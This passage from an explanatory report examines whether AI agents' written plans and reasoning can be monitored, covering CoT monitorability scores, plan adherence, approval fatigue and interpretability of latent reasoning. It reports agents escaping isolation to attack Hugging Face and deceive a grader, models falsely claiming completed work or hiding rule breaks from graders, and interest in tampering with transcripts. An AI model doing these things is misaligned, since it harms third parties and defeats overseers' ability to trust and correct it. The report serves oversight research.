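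Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the gap that Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged, in which a model writes out reasoning it needs but leaves out something important. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, diagnose thyroid conditions, and compared its answers with and without one fact about the patient. If the model gives the right diagnosis with probability $p_1$ when it has the fact and $p_0$ when it doesn't, then the share of correct diagnoses that depended on the fact is at least

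$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

This share averaged 19% for the patient's sex and was 24% for another clinical detail. The written reasoning almost never revealed either influence, even though the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis in these cases without it.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring becomes reliable when a model must spend enough consecutive steps mainly on what the monitor is meant to detect. METR's hard clues probably meet that condition, but the patient's sex probably doesn't, because it can slightly influence many steps without being the subject of any of them.

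In the same way, the cloud-bill agent could have a slight tendency to treat vague replies as consent and never write about it.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

A monitor for the cloud-bill agent needs to notice bad runs without flagging too many good ones. Guan and colleagues score this by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good runs that it doesn't flag. The monitor's score is TPR times TNR. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are bad because the agent shuts down a server before its owner has replied. A monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but scores 0, because its TPR is 0. A monitor that flags nine of the 10 bad runs and 99 of the 990 good ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Deciding by coin flip would score about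 0.25.

The score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are, so developers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. The second monitor would get only 0.15 on the F1 score, a common alternative, because most of its alarms are false when bad runs are so rare.

The calculation is harder when researchers add a hint, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers, by the formula for $R$. A monitor gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least 71% of them.

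The score was quite low when the reasoning was short, so a monitor given only a five-line plan might miss a lot. Monitors also missed some simple lies that take hardly any reasoning. For example, models sometimes falsely claimed to have finished when tools failed and the task was impossible.

OpenAI found no meaningful decline in two large training runs, those for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, the score rose at the start and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with how much the models wrote, which supports Korbak and colleagues' warning about rewarding short reasoning.

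To check that the tests would detect uninformative reasoning, OpenAI trained a model to produce it, and the model's score fell sharply. Training another model to avoid a few topics lowered its score on one of 13 tests. A developer who ran only a few of the tests could easily miss such a change.

Other developers can now run the tests that OpenAI has released. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and finds the two equally monitorable on tests about which steps a model took.

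### Paying for a longer explanation

Larger models do more computation for each token, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI tested whether a smaller model that writes more could be a good substitute for a larger one. It pre-trained models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and ran each with different amounts of reasoning.

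A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it used more computing power to run and was slightly less capable than the larger model would have been with the same extra computation. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

Suppose a large model costs ten times as much per token as a small one. If the large model uses 500 tokens to plan the server shutdowns and the small one uses 8,000, the small one costs 1.6 times as much to run but gives the monitor 16 times as much text. The extra text might be worth the cost for an agent that can switch off payroll, but not for one that sorts receipts.

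OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The comparison also left out waiting time, which matters if a customer is watching the agent work. A developer that turned down a faster latent planner to keep a readable plan would be accepting the same kind of tax.

### Can models control their reasoning text?

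A model that could control its reasoning might be able to hide a bad plan from a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tests this ability with harmless instructions. OpenAI took problems from existing benchmarks and added a rule about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words or ending every sentence with a given word. OpenAI gave the resulting set of more than 13,000 tasks to 13 models.

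The frontier models followed the rule between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but continued. OpenAI finds this reassuring because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase might also struggle to keep a bad intention out of it. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased their control slightly.

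Following a rule about lowercase letters is only a rough proxy for evading a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that, across 12 models, the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the rule and the monitoring test. OpenAI treats the control score as an early warning and has reported it for new frontier models since GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Low control also doesn't prevent accidental omissions. The thyroid model needed no special control over its reasoning to leave out the patient's sex. The result also doesn't apply to a plan that an agent writes for its user, because that plan is ordinary output. As METR points out, developers train models to follow instructions about their outputs, but not about their reasoning. The cloud-bill agent could probably write its five-line plan in lowercase, or leave out a step, if asked.

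### How often do agents keep to their own plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans and carry them out on four agent benchmarks. The plan stayed in the agent's prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had taken every step the program could score, in the planned order, allowing for other actions in between.

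On three of the benchmarks, which covered web browsing, coding and simulated household tasks, the agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. On the fourth, WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents kept to longer plans less often. Across all models and benchmarks, they kept to between 13% and 69% of plans with four or five steps, like the cloud-bill plan, but to no more than a third of plans with more than ten steps.

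The check is strict because one missed step counts as a failure. Departing from a plan can be sensible, as in the payroll case, but the manager who approved the original plan would need to know about the change.

Software can also enforce the plan by controlling which step the agent works on. With enforcement, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding benchmark. Part of the gain on the household tasks may come from extra attempts, because the best method there carried out several plans and picked the most promising run.

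### Change a step and see what happens

Even if an agent does everything in its plan, the plan might not be why it acted that way. A better test is to change a step in the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

The company could build a copy of its system with fake servers and owners, including a payroll server that gets traffic only at the end of the month. It could run the agent 50 times with "find the idle ones" and 50 times with the manager's edited line, which makes the agent check the month ends too. The effect of the edit is

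$$P(\text{payroll shut down} \mid \text{original}) - P(\text{payroll shut down} \mid \text{edited})$$

Suppose the agent shuts down payroll in 45 of 50 runs with the original wording and 3 of 50 with the edit. The effect is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, so the agent depends heavily on that line. If it still shut down payroll in 41 of the edited runs, the effect would be only 0.08. The agent would be choosing servers mostly by some other rule, and the manager's correction would have falsely reassured them.

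This works because the tester knows what a faithful agent should do after the edit. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests written reasoning on tasks where the expected result of an edit is also known. One example is a marking rubric, where the item scores add up to the final mark. If the researchers change an item, they know exactly how a faithful model's final mark should change.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on coding agents, though the researchers wrote the plans. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The researchers added, removed or reordered steps and examined 21,120 runs across four models.

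When the plan omitted the instruction to reproduce the bug, two DeepSeek models almost never did it, though they had often skipped it anyway. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still did it in some runs, but less consistently than when they had no plan. When the plan put this step after the fix, Devstral-small still tended to do it first. Repeating the plan every five steps made all four models more successful. The plans had some influence, but they competed with habits from training. An agent with a strong habit of shutting down idle servers might do so even if its plan is to wait.

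### Swapping the reasoning behind an action

Other researchers have changed the reasoning an agent writes just before it acts. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which an agent moves files but must leave locked ones alone. The agent occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed, without its new state, so it has to keep track of which files are locked. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it wrote out its reasoning.

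Filler of the same length didn't give the same benefit, so extra computation alone can't explain the improvement. Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on that reasoning even though it contradicted the events in the prompt.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared editing an agent's written reasoning with editing its hidden states. The agent had to find a key and open a door in a small grid world. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision and made the agent choose a move immediately, its choice followed the inserted text. The edits they tried on hidden states had much less effect. Wang says that repeated results of this kind, with computation properly matched, would weaken the case for treating reasoning as latent.

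The same experiment also partly supports the sceptics. The agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the agent stated a choice in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The text strongly influenced the agent's choice, but a monitor that waited for a clear statement of intent would have detected the choice late.

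Editing an agent's reasoning to see whether its answer changes can give misleading results. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in an agent's reasoning and found that its answers hardly changed in 96% of cases for science questions, compared with 20% for maths. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning was for show. But the audit covered only 30 traces, and the agent kept writing after the edit, often noticing and correcting the contradiction. If the cloud-bill agent reads "skip the owners", writes "that would be unsafe" and messages them anyway, its reasoning is working as it should, even though the edit didn't change what it did.

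A model may also respond differently to text that someone else has inserted than to text it wrote itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects on decisions. It recommends having the model write many continuations and selecting those with the wanted content. The company could have its agent draft many plans, then compare the runs whose plans mention month-end traffic with those whose plans don't.

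These tests are more useful to the manager, who needs to know whether the agent will obey an edited line, than to someone investigating why the agent shut down payroll on a particular day. As Bürger and colleagues point out, comparing rates across many runs can't show what influenced any one of them.

An agent can also rely too much on its written notes. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, some notes correctly described a file as unlocked just before a new event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its old notes and in 10 if it couldn't. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. Similarly, the cloud-bill agent might write on Monday that an owner has agreed to a server shutdown, receive a message on Tuesday withdrawing the agreement, and shut down the server because of Monday's note.

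## Can people check readable plans over very long runs?

A faithful plan protects the company only if somebody reads it. The cloud-bill plan is about 30 words long, so the finance manager can get through it in seven seconds. The full trajectory is much longer. A token is about three quarters of a word, and a typical adult reads around 250 words a minute, so a run of a million tokens would take

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{250} = 3{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 50 \text{ hours}$$

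That is more than a working week of reading for one agent. A thousand such agents would produce 50,000 hours of reading, or about 25 years of full-time work. Their five-line plans would take only two hours to read, so it matters a great deal how much a person can learn from the plans alone.

### Do people notice bad plans?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An assistant running on GPT-3.5 wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, and carried them out in a simulation. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

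People trusted most of the plans, whether or not they were good. In the clearest case, the plan put two currency exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it failed every time the plan wasn't edited. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% of people distrusted it.

Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged sound plans. The agent succeeded at setting alarms 95% of the time without human involvement, compared with 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Across all six tasks, the average plan scored 3.8 out of 5 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it. Correcting actions helped more consistently, mainly on a trip-planning task where the plan was fine but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Success on that task rose from 6% to 23% when people could step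 in while the agent was working.

The trust results look somewhat worse than they are. One of the flawed plans, for paying a credit card bill, worked 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable, though He and colleagues counted that as a mistake. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model, and the participants had little at stake, earning a bonus of only £0.05 for each high-quality plan or correct result. A finance manager who knows about the payroll server has a better chance of spotting a problem. Still, a lot of real reviewing is probably like that of the participant who commented, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

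Approving a good plan also doesn't guarantee a correct result. The agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was of the highest quality.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention.

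Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

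Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This is encouraging, because it suggests that people read the plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans, since a user might reject a plan just to have the work done another way. Plans also come up much less often than permission requests, which can number in the hundreds each day. Someone who had to review a hundred plans a day might start approving them without much thought too.

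*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one remedy for this fatigue. It points out that a plan gives the reviewer much more information than the raw one-line command most products display.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

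Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap after controlling for how much people used agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from tiredness and pressure to deliver, which would explain why a warning makes little difference.

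### Reading from the top down

A hierarchy of subgoals could make the job much smaller. Suppose the agent's five subgoals each open into five smaller ones, and so on for four levels. The bottom level then has $5^4 = 625$ pieces, and in a run of a million tokens each piece covers 1,600 tokens. To follow one branch all the way down, the manager reads five lines at each level and then one piece of the trajectory. With $b$ branches at each level and $N$ pieces at the bottom, the number of lines is

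$$b \log_b N = 5 \times 4 = 20$$

Those 20 lines take about half a minute to read, and the 1,600 tokens take about five minutes. The manager knows that some servers are busy only at month end, so "find the idle ones" is the obvious branch to open. A level or two down, the manager finds the mistake in a line such as "fetch four weeks of traffic", because four weeks can miss the month end.

But the manager has read less than 0.2% of the run. If one of the 625 pieces is harmful and nothing above it hints at the problem, opening ten pieces at random has a 1.6% chance of finding it. The method depends on how well the upper levels indicate problems in the pieces below.

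*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's finished work as a structured workflow with people who reviewed it as a chat. The workflow group recalled 94% of the agent's major steps, significantly more than the chat group. The workflow also made it easier to see that, in one task, the agent had read some existing reviews but never used them to filter out old ones. It was less useful when the agent treated a fictional place as a real European one, because the steps were correctly arranged and the error was factual.

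A hierarchy should therefore be best at revealing missing, unnecessary or misordered steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted such errors in AI-written plans to study how closely people examine the plans.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for more caution. It reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system that shows users an editable plan. In the first study, participants had the agent's full step-by-step record with summaries, but 16 of 31 completed attempts at the set tasks ended in a wrong result. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after a break.

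The second study tried shorter displays. A summary built around the task's requirements helped people find errors the most, and a flowchart of the agent's process helped the least. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The final design listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they had missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

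For the cloud-bill plan, this suggests putting the assumption next to the subgoal, as in "Find the idle ones (no traffic for four weeks)". The extra words take a second or two to read, and the manager can then dispute the assumption if she disagrees with it.

### What the top level can hide

Vague subgoals are the simplest problem. "Clean up unused resources" might mean deleting a few empty folders or deleting the only backup, and the manager has no particular reason to open that branch of the plan. A developer could require the agent to state what each subgoal will affect and whether the agent can undo it, though the agent might still get either wrong.

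Plans also change during a run. If the agent revises its five-line plan 200 times, reading every version takes 24 minutes. That total is manageable, but it comes with 200 interruptions. Showing only the changed lines would help, as would asking for approval only when a change affects something important, such as which servers to shut down. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, some of whom had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked. Of that group, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

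People may also see a mistake and let it pass. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants overlooked the point where an error began because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later.

Harm is hardest to catch when it comes from a step that looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but the script can contain any command.

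*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even the full command may not contain the information needed to judge an action. The command that shuts down the payroll server looks just like the one that shuts down a forgotten test server. The manager would have to connect the command with the date of the next payroll run, which might be in a different branch or in no branch at all.

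Readers also cannot always trust the description of a low-level step. In *When Should Users Check?*, the agent's most common error was describing one action and carrying out another.

### Readable reasoning that nobody was monitoring

The Hugging Face incident shows that readable reasoning can be of little help if nobody reads it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automated grader.

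OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs like these. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what had happened, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitor would have handled something unfamiliar. It is still believable, given how explicit the agents were.

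People at OpenAI had already seen some of the signs:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advised that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | Staff investigated an outage and found that agents had compromised an internal system |
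| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after making repairs |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 to 20 | OpenAI noticed more suspicious activity and connected it to the breach |

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise in early July how important the agents' messages were. More reading might have helped, but someone with the authority to stop the tests also had to connect the evidence.

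OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to monitor the reasoning in every workload where a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule might have changed the decision on June 27.

The incident also shows a limit of reading one agent's plan at a time. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work originating with a single coordinating agent, often through other agents. A reviewer with only one agent's list of subgoals might see a small technical task without knowing its purpose. To audit a group like this, people need a record of who asked whom to do what.

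### How investigators read it afterwards

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person 65,000 hours to read. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total, which is not enough to read three transcripts.

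So the investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often directed large groups of other agents, and picked out passages for the investigators to examine. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. By the end, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes.

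The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take at least 33 hours to read at 500 words a page. Wijk and colleagues say the analysis was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. It was also hard to check, because a short passage from a transcript could make little sense without a lot of the surrounding text.

The AI readers also made plain mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another AI reader review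 the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved it.

How the investigators phrased a question could also change the answer a great deal. When they asked how many agents had shown an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, a strict reading of the question gave about 20%, while earlier, looser versions gave around 50%. Reporting only one of these figures would make the result seem more precise than it was.

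The investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the AI readers either. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the investigators were relying on a model to report on copies of itself. They saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught one.

They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. Nobody had that much time, and without AI help the investigation would have covered only a tiny fraction of the evidence.

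### Is this still human auditability?

AI reviewers already do better than people at some kinds of checking. Anthropic gave its automated reviewer the same dangerous commands it had shown 1,053 testers, and the reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six commands that the reviewer missed, so having a person also check every command would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

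This is consistent with what the Hugging Face investigators found. Recognising one clearly dangerous command takes a moment of attention, and fatigue doesn't affect an automated reviewer after 50 requests. Reconstructing why hundreds of agents acted as they did takes much more judgement about what matters. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

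People can still audit the agent if the AI reader gives them specific findings and points to the evidence. If it reports "the agent treated four weeks without traffic as idle" and links to the passage, the manager can check that in a few minutes and apply knowledge that neither model had, such as when payroll runs. If it reports only that the plan was safe, the manager has to rely on the AI reader's judgment.

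Links to the text help with false claims, but they can't reveal what the AI reader left out. One way to estimate that is to read a random sample. Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript, which let them estimate how much of the agents' activity their data covered. Sampling works well for common problems and badly for rare ones. If one passage in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing any:

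$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

To test how well the AI reader catches rare problems, the company could plant known examples, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command in each tester's session. It might add 50 harmful passages to copies of old transcripts and count how many the AI reader reports. If the reader reported 45, that would be reassuring about similar harms, but the company would learn little about harms nobody had thought to plant. The company could also have another developer's model read the same transcripts, since it might be less likely to miss the same problems.

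All of these checks end with a person reading a passage and deciding whether the AI reader got it right. The manager could check the line about four weeks of traffic this way, but could not read a vector.

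## Can a latent plan be checked without words?

The finance manager can't read a vector, but software might be able to interpret it for her. If the software could reliably show her what the cloud-bill agent plans to do, a latent plan would be much less of a problem for her. Researchers have three main ways of looking inside a model.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one known property from hidden states. To build one for the cloud-bill agent, the developer would record its hidden states in many test runs, label the runs in which it shut down a server without the owner's agreement, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. In its simplest form, a probe is

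$$P(\text{no agreement} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability.

The logit lens takes a hidden state from partway through a model's computation and uses it to score the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a word. This produces a ranked list of tokens and needs no training.

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe hidden states in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. The verbaliser $V$ turns a hidden state into a description, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the error

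$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

on the theory that a description can help only if it contains information about the vector. On Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions ended up accounting for 60% to 80% of the variation in hidden states. Activation oracles, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also covers, answer specific questions about a hidden state instead.

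### Finding an intention nobody was looking for

Probes can work well on a known problem. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitoring of written and latent reasoning in three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One version wrote out its reasoning. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used continuous thoughts, and SIM-CoT also trained a decoder to turn each thought back into the step it replaced. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and trained the models to rely on it. The hint was always correct, so the monitor's task was to detect whether the model would have given the same answer without it.

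Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen hint-driven answer as more suspicious than one that wasn't hint-driven. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were trained on GSM8k (maths) and ECQA (common-sense questions), and the other two columns show their scores on unfamiliar questions.

| Model and monitor | GSM8k | SVAMP (new maths) | ECQA | SIQA (new questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
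| Written reasoning, reading the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, reading logit-lens output | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, reading logit-lens output | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written. In maths, the written reasoning often revealed that the model had used a hint, because the model calculated one number and then answered with another. This mismatch appeared in 79% of hint-driven answers and 4% of the rest. The text helped the monitor much less on common-sense questions, where a model can write plausible support for almost any answer.

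That conclusion holds up better on familiar questions than on new ones. When the probe moved from ECQA to SIQA, its score fell by 0.05 with written reasoning, 0.17 with CODI and 0.25 with SIM-CoT, which left SIM-CoT's probe close to chance. The missing text can't fully explain the drop, because a probe on a model that answered without any reasoning still scored 0.88 on SIQA. But agents constantly face new situations, and these results come from small models with a behavior that the researchers trained into them.

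A probe also detects only the problems that someone thought to label. If it was trained to detect plans that lack the owners' agreement, it would probably miss a plan to delete the backups, while a manager reading a written plan could object to either problem.

Verbalisers do better here because nobody has to specify the problem in advance. In one training run, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why, but the verbaliser described the line as a way to mislead a grader. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Verbaliser descriptions suggested that it had decided the user was a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into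 English but paired with untranslated answers.

The second case is more convincing because the researchers confirmed the lead independently. This confirmation is necessary because verbalisers also produce false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true.

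Training the two copies together may create a deeper problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used an artificial setting in which the truth was known, and found that such pairs consistently developed private codes, with false statements that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of codes in their own verbalisers, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction. This is reassuring about codes hidden in word choice, but less so about false content, which paraphrasing and translation would preserve.

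Long runs are also harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) note in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so they try averaging the hidden states over a stretch of text. Averaging helped reveal that a model was inventing results after a tool broke, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because that word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. If the cloud-bill agent's decision to ignore an owner took up only one or two tokens, averaging would probably hide it.

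### Do the readouts add up to a plan?

Coconut and CODI hardly use their continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable reasoning in grade-school maths instead. On the maths problems, the GPT-2 versions settled on their final answers after 54% to 69% of their latent steps, compared with 99% of the steps for written reasoning.

Researchers tried to recover a model's latent reasoning by applying the logit lens to each thought and searching the ten highest-ranked tokens for the numbers in a correct solution. One problem was to find how long someone spends on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. Coconut's top readouts included 30, 40 and 70 in the right order, with other tokens in between.

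When numbers that appeared in the question were counted, the search found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of the problems they got wrong. It found solutions borrowed from other problems at most 8% of the time, so luck alone doesn't explain the matches.

This search needs the correct solution in advance, which nobody has for an agent's plan. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method, which proposes a calculation that could have produced each readout, changes a number in the question, and tests whether the readout changes to match. With Coconut on GPT-2, it found a full chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when every check had to pass, and 93% when only one in three checks had to pass. It did much worse with Coconut on a larger Llama model. It also did worse on wrong answers, by up to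 62 percentage points, and those are the answers an investigator would most want to check.

It also works only with whole numbers that fit in one token. The readouts rarely included a plus or a times sign, so the search had to infer the operation. Both models learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models with weaker ties to language may be harder to read.

Even a clean readout may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model with fixed placeholder tokens in place of Coconut's continuous thoughts, so it passed no vectors along. Its readouts showed the same apparent search through a graph, and on maths they contained more of the correct intermediate results than CODI's. Removing Coconut's thoughts cut its maths accuracy from 36% to 8%, so the thoughts do matter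 there. But finding an intermediate result such as "30" in a thought doesn't prove that the model used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about the logit lens in general.

Developers can make latent reasoning easier to read by training for it. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with its own text decoder. The decoded reasoning contained every expected intermediate result in order on about half of the questions, a higher share than for the other latent models tested. For the other half, a manager would still lack a complete, ordered plan to read.

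### Are looped models easier to read?

A looped model may be more readable than an ordinary model with the same number of layer applications. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, so its last layers learned to turn the result of any loop into words. An ordinary model is not trained to turn the output of its middle layers into words.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) used this to follow Huginn through 260 multiple-choice questions. When the model was asked how starfish are classified, its leading answer was "fish" in the early loops and "echinoderm" later. It changed its leading answer in this way in 32% of runs, usually dropping the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. An overseer could log these changes and look more closely at the words where they occur.

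This readability depends on which layer is read. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro, a model trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. The top readout matched the model's final output up to 92% of the time at those points, but only 71% of the time one layer before the end of the last loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied the logit lens to Huginn during arithmetic and got digits from some of its repeated layers, but words like "weekend" and "classrooms" from another.

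The more basic objection is that each readout is only a guess at the next word. This is easy to miss on multiple-choice questions, where the next word is the whole answer. Suppose a looped cloud-bill agent is about to start step 4, and its four loops give "Confirm", "Confirm", "Shut", "Shut". The manager can tell that the agent considered checking again and decided against it, but not that it counts an unanswered message as a yes, because explaining that would take a sentence.

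Verbalisers do write sentences, but they are weak on details. The manager already knows the plan is about shutting down idle servers. She needs to know that "idle" means four weeks without traffic, and a verbaliser might well get that number wrong.

### Editing a vector

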